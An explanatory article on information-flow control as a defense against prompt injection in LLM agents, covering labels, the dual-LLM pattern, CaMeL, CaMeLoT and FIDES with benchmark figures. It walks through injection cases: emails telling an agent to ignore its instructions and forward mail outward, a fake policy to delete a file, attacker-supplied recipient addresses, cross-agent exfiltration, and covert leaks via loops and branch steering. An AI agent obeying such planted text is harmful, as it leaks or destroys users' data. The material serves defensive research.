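# Information-flow control as a defense against prompt injection in LLM agents

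## Prompt injection and how labels restrict an agent's actions

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a task by running other software, for example to search a mailbox, open web pages, edit files or pay invoices. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Information-flow control is one defense. Software labels every piece of data by how far it can be trusted and who may read it, carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks them before the agent acts. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of this approach in 1976 for ordinary programs that handle secrets.

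*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. A user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, sent by an attacker, tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, it uses the user's own permissions to leak company mail. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists real incidents in which attackers used injections to reach private code repositories on GitHub.

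### The agent loop and the attacker

Most agents run in a loop. The application sends the model a conversation that opens with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It also sends a list of tools, which are functions such as reading emails or sending a message, along with the arguments each one takes. The model returns either a reply in plain language or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions. The application runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. The planner is the part of the agent that decides, with the model's help, which tool to call next. Because the application runs or refuses each call the model requests, a defense outside the model can block a call before it runs.

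Every message in the conversation carries a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the application joins them all into one string before the model reads it. The user's request and a stranger's email arrive in the same stream of tokens, and only the model's training inclines it to obey the request and treat the email as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before any user input goes in. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. English grammar doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, and the paper cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning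 reliably gave models a usable boundary between the two.

Researchers who study these defenses mostly assume the same attacker. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the model and the tool descriptions. The attacker controls some of the data that tools return, such as a web page or a bug report, and may observe the effects of certain tool calls. Narisetty and colleagues add that the attacker knows how the system works, including its defense, and can try repeatedly, but cannot tamper with the model's weights or the enforcement software.

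These assumptions exclude some real attacks. Kim and colleagues classify instructions hidden in third-party tool descriptions as a separate type of attack. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting hostile text into the request, the only input the agent trusts completely.

### Defenses inside the model

The obvious remedy is to make the model, or a second model beside it, better at spotting injections. Researchers commonly test this with AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated environments: a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, a Slack team, a travel service and a bank. Each test pairs an ordinary user task, such as summarizing unread mail and forwarding it to the team lead, with an injection task that the attacker wants done. The benchmark places the attacker's text inside an otherwise realistic email or file, where a stranger's words would naturally appear. After the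 run, fixed check functions inspect the simulated environment to see whether the email was sent or the money was transferred, so no language model has to judge the result. *AgentDojo* (2024) reports 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The suite has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers usually report the share of attacks that succeed and the utility, meaning the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

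A low attack success rate on a fixed set of injections is weak evidence that a defense is secure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses, some against injection and some against jailbreaks (users persuading a model to break its own rules), with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack text based on a score, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

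The AgentDojo results are the most relevant to agents. Only 2% of the benchmark's stock attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but the adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%. For Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Detectors that screen incoming text did little better, though PIGuard limited the rate to 71%. One injection that got past a detector claimed that company policy required staff to log any calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. Because this resembles a routine office instruction, a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate instructions.

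Model-level training has improved since. Nasr and colleagues had observed that adversarial training brings meaningful robustness only when the attacks evolve inside the training loop, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find injections, whose attacks are then used to harden other models. OpenAI's safety card of October 7, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), reports 97.13% robustness to indirect injection (the kind that arrives in data) for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, according to Bao Yilong's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the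 security firm Gray Swan.

These are large gains, and they may be enough for an agent with little power to do harm, but a bank or a hospital may want a guarantee that the model will refuse. The gains were also measured only against particular attackers. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where 4.7% of attacks succeeded with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They conclude that defenses inside the model sometimes work and are worth having as one layer, but that no amount of training or filtering can guarantee that the model will refuse.

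### Labels and joins

Information-flow control gives up on recognizing malicious text. It starts from where the text came from.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, where untrusted means that an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label marks who may read the data, and in the simplest scheme it is either public or secret. Each pair is ordered from less restrictive to more restrictive. Trusted is below untrusted, because the agent may do more with trusted data, and public is below secret. Information may flow up this order freely but not down.

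When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label too. The rule for finding it is the join, written ⊔, which gives the least restrictive label that respects both inputs:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ secret = secret

A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted, because one planted sentence can compromise an otherwise trusted document. An ordered set of labels in which any two have a join is strictly a join-semilattice, though the literature usually calls it a lattice. Combining integrity and confidentiality gives four labels. The lowest is (trusted, public), the default for the developer's instructions and the user's request, and the highest is (untrusted, secret).

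Labels with only two values are crude for an office, where nearly everything is secret from somebody. A finer confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When data from two sources is combined, the join of their labels is the intersection of the lists, because only people allowed to read both sources should see the result. An integrity label can likewise list everyone who could have written the data. Its join is the union of the lists, because any writer on either list might have shaped the result.

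Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through an example with three colleagues and no attacker at all. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered mail in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, which Alex and Priya may read. Marco has also written, is curious about the numbers, and has no right to see them yet. By the time the agent drafts a reply to Marco it has read both emails, so the draft carries the label

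{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not on the list, so the agent may not send the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the sales email, its readers would have included Alex, Priya and Marco, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

### Label, propagate, check

The procedure has three steps in a running agent. First, data is labeled as it enters the agent. Text from a public web search is labeled public and untrusted, while text from a well-maintained company database is labeled confidential and trusted. A label can cover a whole tool result or a single field, such as the subject line of an email.

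Next, the software passes the labels of inputs on to everything derived from them, which is called taint tracking. A programmer can list the inputs of an ordinary function, but nobody can say with certainty which parts of a long conversation influenced a given sentence of a language model's output. To be safe, Costa and colleagues' software keeps a context label, the join of the labels of everything the planner's model has read so far, and attaches it to everything the model produces, including tool calls. The label of a tool call's result is the join of the labels of the call, its arguments, and any stored data the tool read.

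The last step is a check before each tool call. A policy engine compares the labels with a policy, a rule that allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The engine is ordinary software that does not consult the model, so the wording of an email cannot change a label. In the project-summary case, the attacker's message makes the context untrusted as soon as the model reads it. Even if the model is fooled and tries to forward company mail, the engine will block the call because it came from an untrusted context.

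### Two basic policies

That refusal applies the first of two policies that Costa and colleagues treat as fundamental. This policy covers consequential actions, meaning tool calls that could do harm if an attacker chose them. If the choice of tool carries the label ℓ₀ and its arguments carry ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the call may run only if the join ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is trusted. The second policy protects confidentiality by allowing a call to send data to a set of recipients R only if every recipient belongs to the data's permitted readers S (R ⊆ S).

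The two overlap without either making the other redundant:

| Requested tool call | Trusted context required | Permitted readers required |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email has the agent send private mail to an outsider | Stops it | Stops it |
| An injected email has the agent delete a calendar entry | Stops it | Lets it through |
| The agent replies to Marco after reading Priya's figures, in a firm that trusts all internal mail | Lets it through | Stops it |

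With the confidentiality policy alone, an attacker can still hijack the agent. The policy keeps data from reaching anyone outside the data's list of readers, but it doesn't stop the attacker from making the agent delete things, because deletion sends data to no one. With the integrity policy alone, injected text cannot trigger a consequential action, but the agent may still send data to people outside that list if it decides to do so in a trusted context. Security researchers call this robust declassification: secrets may be released, but an attacker cannot cause the release. Costa and colleagues reason that one can assume such a release is intentional. That is a generous assumption about a language model, since the reply to Marco was a mistake made in a context nobody had tampered with. When an agent enforces both policies, it sends a message only if no untrusted text influenced that action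 and every recipient was already entitled to the contents.

In this basic form, neither policy covers what the agent tells its own user. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so a planted email can still distort the summary the user sees.

### The tainted context

The cautious rule for labeling a model's output makes the scheme safe but also clumsy. A context label can rise during a task but never fall. Once one message from a stranger enters the conversation, the whole context is untrusted, and the first policy blocks every consequential action, including the ones the user asked for at the start. Confidentiality tightens in the same way. After reading Priya's sales figures, Alex's agent cannot write to Marco about lunch without asking.

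Any mailbox that accepts outside email returns untrusted text, so the project summary never reaches the manager, even when no attacker has written. Costa and colleagues describe a simpler task that also fails, in which the agent must read the top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. The user's request determines which two tools to call and who receives the message, and the emails supply only its contents. But the model requests the Slack call after reading the emails, so the call inherits their label.

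The agent could ask its user to approve each blocked call. But people who approve requests all day stop reading them, and Microsoft cites this loss of vigilance, along with the loss of autonomy, as a reason to want fewer such prompts. Finer tracking of what influenced the model's output would help in some cases. Costa and colleagues point to work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, so that it can carry a less restrictive label. This doesn't help with a summary of the emails, because the summary depends on them. For the Slack task, the planner can avoid the problem more directly by keeping the emails in a variable, a named slot in its memory, and passing them on without its model reading them.

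## The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed an assistant that uses two models to handle untrusted text. The privileged LLM plans, requests tool calls and never sees untrusted text. The quarantined LLM reads the untrusted text and returns an answer, but it has no tools, and Willison assumes that an injection may take it over at any moment. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tool calls, stores each result in a variable and gives the privileged LLM only the variable's name.

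Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged LLM.
2. The privileged LLM asks for the latest email and names a variable to hold it, $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it there.
3. The privileged LLM requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined LLM.
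4. The quarantined LLM returns a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the privileged LLM only that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged LLM asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller puts the text on the screen.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, only a model that cannot delete anything reads it, though the instruction can still distort the summary.

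Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged LLM never sees the quarantined LLM's output. If the quarantined LLM sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged LLM. The controller still withholds free text from the privileged LLM, because it could contain another injection.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged LLM defeats the protection. It also does not protect a user who pastes hostile text into the request. A hijacked quarantined LLM could still encode private data in its answer and persuade the user to paste it into an attacker's website.

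### Control flow and data flow

The pattern has a further gap, which Willison had not noticed. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper that introduced the defense CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged LLM plans to find the notes, have the quarantined LLM extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but can make the quarantined LLM return a different address, so that the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

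Control flow is which steps run and in what order, and data flow is which values pass between them. The dual-LLM pattern protects only the control flow. That is nearly enough for some requests. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a request to send today's schedule to a boss whose address the agent already has when it makes the plan. A malicious calendar entry could corrupt the message but not redirect it. Bob's address, by contrast, comes from the data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call such a request "param-open" because the user names the action and leaves its details to whatever the agent reads. They note that people typically don't spell out every argument.

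### CaMeL's plan and interpreter

CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces their step-by-step exchange with a program. The privileged LLM reads the user's request and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. Debenedetti and colleagues chose Python because language models write it well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan and makes the tool calls. The plan calls the quarantined LLM as a function, which must return data of a declared type, such as an email address.

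Because the interpreter evaluates every expression, it can record which values went into which others. It attaches tags called capabilities to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a capability consists of sources, which record where the value came from, and readers, which record who may see it. For example, the readers of a calendar event might be the user and the people invited. Sources and readers serve the same purposes as the integrity and confidentiality labels described earlier.

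Each tool has a policy, written as a short Python function. Before a call, the interpreter passes this function the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and the function either allows the call or denies it with a reason. For example, in AgentDojo's banking tasks, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from a trusted source.

In this design, the planner's model reads the user's request but no untrusted content, so its context stays untainted for the whole task. Fetching a hostile email taints only the variable that holds the email and anything computed from it.

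### A plan, line by line

Willison illustrates this with a user who wants to remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting and says that Bob's address is in the last email. In simplified form, the privileged LLM might write:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting.")
```

The policy for reading mail always allows the first line. The interpreter stores the message in `email` and marks it untrusted, since anyone could have sent it.

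On the second line, the quarantined LLM reads the message. The interpreter accepts an answer only if it has the form of an email address, so an injection cannot pass along a paragraph of instructions, but it can still supply the wrong address. The interpreter marks `address` as untrusted whether or not it is correct, because its value depends on `email`.

In the third line, the subject and body are trusted because the privileged LLM wrote them from the user's request. The recipient is untrusted, and the policy for sending mail requires a trusted one. If the user's policies already list the address as known, the system sends the message. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

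The policy cannot distinguish Bob's real address from the attacker's, because both came from the same email and carry the same label. The user is therefore asked about a genuine new address for Bob too, and has to recognize the right one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents by Zac Garby, Andrew Gordon and David Sands, reproduces this behavior. In its version of a CaMeL agent, an injected email cannot change the subject or the body, and the extracted address stays untrusted.

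If the message carried a private document, as in the first request about Bob, it would also matter who is allowed to read that document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy on permitted readers for CaMeL. Such a policy would block sending the document to an attacker's address without asking the user.

Splitting the work between two models can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined LLM could be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the larger planning model would then see the request but none of the mail.

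### Checking the whole plan

A CaMeL policy is checked against each tool call just before it runs. Some rules, however, concern the order of calls or something that must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues take their examples from a security operations center, where an agent handles alerts about possible intrusions. One rule lets the agent cut a computer off from the network only after the incident team has approved it. Another requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate any incident ticket it opens. Checking a single call can't establish that the agent has followed the second rule, because the agent breaks it by never making a required call.

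Their system, CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, checks the plan before any of it runs. It can do this because the privileged LLM has already written the plan down as code. The software turns the code into a finite-state machine, with a state for each point in the plan and transitions for the possible next steps, and marks which tools each path has called and which arguments are tainted. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a machine, then tests it against rules in temporal logic. The rule about tickets looks like this, with shortened names:

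AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "in every state on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". So wherever a plan creates a ticket, every continuation must reach a resolution or an escalation.

If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that shows how. CaMeLoT converts the path into plain language and prompts the privileged LLM to repair the plan. No tool has run by then, so this feedback can't contain anything an attacker planted in a tool's result. The early check also saves the tokens and tool calls that CaMeL would use before reaching a forbidden step.

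Nikolaou and colleagues altered a safe plan by hand in seven ways, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot fully express, so the comparison confirms this limitation but doesn't show how often it matters. CaMeLoT cannot replace run-time checks, because it covers only 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on run-time facts, such as who currently has access to a file. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it treats data of uncertain origin as tainted and assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times.

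### Leaks around the labels

Tracking has to cover decisions based on data as well as copies of it, and CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these decisions. Suppose a plan sets `urgent = False` and changes it to `True` if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the second assignment never runs, and `urgent` can keep its trusted label even though the email determined its value. Garby and colleagues identified this flaw, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their own extension of CaMeL inherits it. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL leaks information when it retries a failed plan, because whether a policy blocks a call can depend on private data.

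Other leaks bypass labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a loop that requests a web page as many times as some secret number. Each request is harmless and contains no secret, but whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests. Errors and running times can also leak information. The paper proposes capping such loops, or blocking calls that change anything while a loop's length depends on secret data.

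A larger gap opens when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one to query a database, one to send notifications and an orchestrator to direct them. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both kept the hostile text in variables, as they should, but the orchestrator inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged LLM read the whole sentence as a trusted request and wrote a plan with an extra step, which emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

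Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs, a message for its privileged LLM and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their capabilities when passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The test used only the benchmark's stock attacks. Better evidence is that every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had passed between agents in a message, which multi-CaMeL prevents.

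### The price of planning first

CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected. It uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

A loss of seven points is modest, but it depends on the model and the tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same benchmark with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no injections. By their count, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 cases, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either CaMeL or CaMeLoT, and they expect stronger planners to do better on these. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan even though there was no attack. The policies cause these refusals, and someone also has to write a policy for every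 tool.

AgentDojo also suits a defense that plans in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so they wrote 60 tasks that all do. For example, a shop might ask for a login at checkout, or a service might email a one-time code that the agent has to fetch before it can continue. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defense, but no model completed any with CaMeL. This shows that the limitation is real, but not how common such tasks are in practice, because Li and colleagues selected for the one thing CaMeL handles worst.

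Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a less extreme test on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which an orchestrator divided among four specialized agents. They switched all policies off, so any loss came from the way CaMeL plans and runs its programs. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program, which was already written, used the wrong data.

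A plan can handle surprises if the planner writes a branch for each one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged LLM never sees the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly queries a quarantined vision model about what is there, checks the answer against an expectation such as "a cookie banner is visible", and picks the next action accordingly. These computer-use plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of each computer-use plan consists of fallbacks that don't run.

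On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, this approach kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when it had five attempts at each task and any successful attempt counted. With a single attempt, it kept 28%. A real user would also need a way to tell which of the five attempts to keep. The planner's instructions made a large difference. On one set of 60 tasks, with three attempts each, the system completed 18% with a generic prompt and 58% with a prompt that taught the planner to observe and verify before acting. Some of CaMeL's failures on Li and colleagues' tasks may therefore come from planners that weren't told to prepare for surprises.

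Policies are also harder to write for a computer-use agent. A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at certain coordinates might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, so Foerster and colleagues left policies out. An attacker who cannot add any action to a plan can still use false observations to steer execution between branches already in it, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

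Stronger planning models should recover more of the lost tasks, since both teams found that results depended heavily on the planner, but they cannot recover all of them. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the steps are only in the email, and the privileged LLM has to write its plan without reading it.

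## FIDES: hiding and revealing data according to its label

FIDES plans one step at a time, so its model can use each result to choose the next call. Costa and colleagues designed it to keep that flexibility without letting every email from a stranger taint the model's context. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### Hiding only what would taint the context

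When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label, ℓ, with the current context label, ℓ_c. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ_c (ℓ is no more restrictive than ℓ_c), the model reads the result directly, because the join of the two labels is still ℓ_c. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result and its label in a new variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In both cases the context label stays the same, even if the tool fetches hostile emails.

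FIDES applies this test separately to each part of a structured result. If a mail server has authenticated the senders of three emails, the model might see the senders' addresses in plain text but only a variable name in place of each email's body. Willison's dual-LLM controller, by contrast, puts every tool result in a variable, even if it is harmless.

A model can complete some tasks using only variable names, without reading the data the variables hold. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Costa and colleagues ran this task with a simpler mode of FIDES that never reveals a variable's contents. The channel names were untrusted, so the model received variables in their place. It requested the messages in each channel, found that the fourth list was empty, and added Alice to the channel whose name was in the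 fourth variable. It never read a channel name or a message, but it did receive the length of each list, which anyone able to post in a channel could have changed.

### A label for each argument

Before a tool call runs, FIDES replaces any variable names in its arguments with the stored values, which keep their original labels. One call can therefore carry several labels. Suppose the user asks the agent to search the web for a topic and send the results to a colleague. When the agent sends the message, the choice of tool is trusted because the model made it in a trusted context, and the recipient is trusted because the model copied it from the user's request. The message body is untrusted because it came from the web.

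The strict policy for consequential actions would block this call because the join of all its labels is untrusted. Separate labels allow a finer policy that requires the tool choice and the recipient to be trusted, but not the body. This policy lets the task through but gives up some protection against an attacker who controls the body and can use it to mislead the colleague. It still stops an attacker from choosing the recipient and thus where the user's data goes, which is much worse when the message contains private documents. The check on permitted readers still applies to the body.

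### Inspecting and querying variables

FIDES gives the planner two tools for finding out what a variable contains. The first, `inspect`, copies the contents into the conversation and joins their label with the context label, so untrusted contents taint the context for the rest of the task.

The second, `query_llm`, sends the contents and a question to a quarantined LLM and stores the answer in another variable. The planner can specify a type for the answer, such as a Boolean (true or false) or an enumeration (one option from a fixed list). Constrained decoding enforces the type by letting the model generate only text that fits it. The answer is still untrusted, but it can be small enough for the planner to inspect at little risk.

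To let policies take account of this, Costa and colleagues add the type to the label. A label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A Boolean carries at most one bit. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, points out that a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, however much the chooser has read. This is about 1.6 bits for three options and eight bits for 256. A string has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow a consequential action after the planner has inspected an untrusted Boolean, but not after it has inspected an untrusted string.

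*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defends the same idea by arguing that an instruction needs some free text, which a number or a fixed option can't supply. In the paper's shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A hostile review can at most produce a wrong score.

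Wrong scores can still do damage, but Jacob and colleagues exclude them from the attacks they try to prevent. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) present *APPA*, a system that reads untrusted data in disposable side conversations. They point out that checking an answer's type doesn't show that it's true, so whoever deploys the agent has to decide whether to trust the answer. They also note that even a fixed list of options can leak a little private data.

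Together, k Boolean answers have 2ᵏ possible combinations and carry up to k bits, so enough of them could reveal a whole document. Because bool ⊔ bool = bool, the context has the same type label after a hundred Boolean answers as after one, and a designer who wants to limit the total information revealed must also count the answers. Similarly, Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists because a long list of numbers could encode text that the planner's model then decodes.

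### Three tasks

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether the planner has to see the data to know what to do next. In a data-independent task, the user's request determines which tools run and in what order, whatever the data turns out to be. The Slack task that defeats a basic planner, forwarding the top three emails to a colleague, is one of these:

```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=colleague, message=emails)
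```

The model requests each line separately. When it requests the second, it has seen only the name of the variable, so the context is still trusted and the call can go ahead.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails, but it needn't be the planner's:

```
emails  = read_emails(number=3)
summary = query_llm("Summarize these", emails, output=string)
send_message(to=colleague, message=summary)
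```

This task is also data-independent because the same three calls run whatever the emails contain. The planner never inspects the summary, so the summary can safely be a string. A policy that also requires trusted arguments would stop a malicious email from distorting the summary, but it would also block every accurate summary of outside mail.

In a data-dependent task, the sequence of tool calls depends on the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

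```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
asked  = query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", emails, output=bool)
inspect(asked)
event  = query_llm("Extract the details", emails, output=event_details)
set_event(event)
```

If the answer is false, the planner stops after the third line. If it is true, the context contains one untrusted bit, and a policy that allows an untrusted Boolean lets the agent create the event. An attacker can make the answer true when it should be false and can choose the meeting's details, but cannot use that bit to tell the planner to delete the mailbox.

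CaMeL could handle this task with an `if` statement written in advance. FIDES doesn't need to prepare the branch, because its planner decides what to do after seeing the answer. For a more open request, the quarantined LLM could choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. This could partly handle a request to do whatever a colleague's email asks, but only for actions that the planner can list without reading the email.

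### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, defined for programs in general. Suppose the agent's tools read and write a store of data, d, in which some entries are public and the rest are secret. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two stores have the same public entries, where L stands for "low" secrecy. Now take any run of the agent that starts from d₁, and let g be the function that describes what its particular sequence of tool calls does to a store. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

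for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂, g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Repeating the same calls on a store with different secrets would leave the same public entries, so no call has copied a secret, or anything computed from one, into a public entry.

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from the choice of that sequence. Schoepe and colleagues illustrate this with a short program in which `h` is secret:

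```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2
output l
```

If `h` is 5, the program sets `l` to 2 and prints it. Repeating those two steps with any other value of `h` would also print 2, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who sees the 2 and knows the program can tell that `h` is not 0. This is an implicit flow, in which information escapes through control flow rather than through a copied value, as with the `urgent` variable in CaMeL. An agent could leak in the same way if it read a confidential staff review and then opened either a public page about promotions or one about redundancy pay. An observer could guess what the review said from the agent's choice of page, even though neither request contains any of the review's text.

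A stronger property, non-interference, rules out implicit flows too. It requires any two runs that start with the same public data to produce the same public results, even if they take different paths. Any decision a model makes after reading a secret may depend on that secret, so Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing non-interference would essentially mean blocking every tool that may write public data, even data unrelated to the secret, once any tool may have read a secret.

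Taint trackers for phones and web browsers make the same compromise. Schoepe and colleagues warn that it is weakest against malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. A hijacked model could exploit flows in much the same way, for example by encoding a secret in the order of harmless-looking calls. FIDES makes hijacking harder by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context, but that protection ends when the planner inspects an untrusted string. The guarantee also does not cover timing or the size of network messages.

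### Attacks in the AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for both the planner and the quarantined LLM and averaging over five runs. The injections named the agent's tools and told it which ones to call. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner. With policies on, none succeeded against any planner.

This result depends on the policies. With them off, FIDES still allowed 21 successful injections, because nothing prevented the planner from inspecting a hostile email and then obeying it. The counts exclude cases that the benchmark scores as successful but that Costa and colleagues do not consider real injections, such as a forbidden call that the policy blocked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reran the two basic label rules on GPT-4o, without the variables. AgentDojo counted 69 successes in 4,745 attacks.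 The software had actually blocked 23 of these, and in the other 46, the attacker wanted only a hotel recommendation in the agent's reply, which the rules didn't cover.

The zero depends on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They labeled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injections targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field mistakenly marked as trusted. Someone deploying an agent would not know in advance which fields attackers will target. The main integrity policy in the test also checked only the label of the tool choice, not the labels of the arguments, so it would not have stopped an attacker from changing the account number on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. The rule against untrusted recipients would address this kind of attack, but the test did not enforce it.

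### Completed tasks

The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
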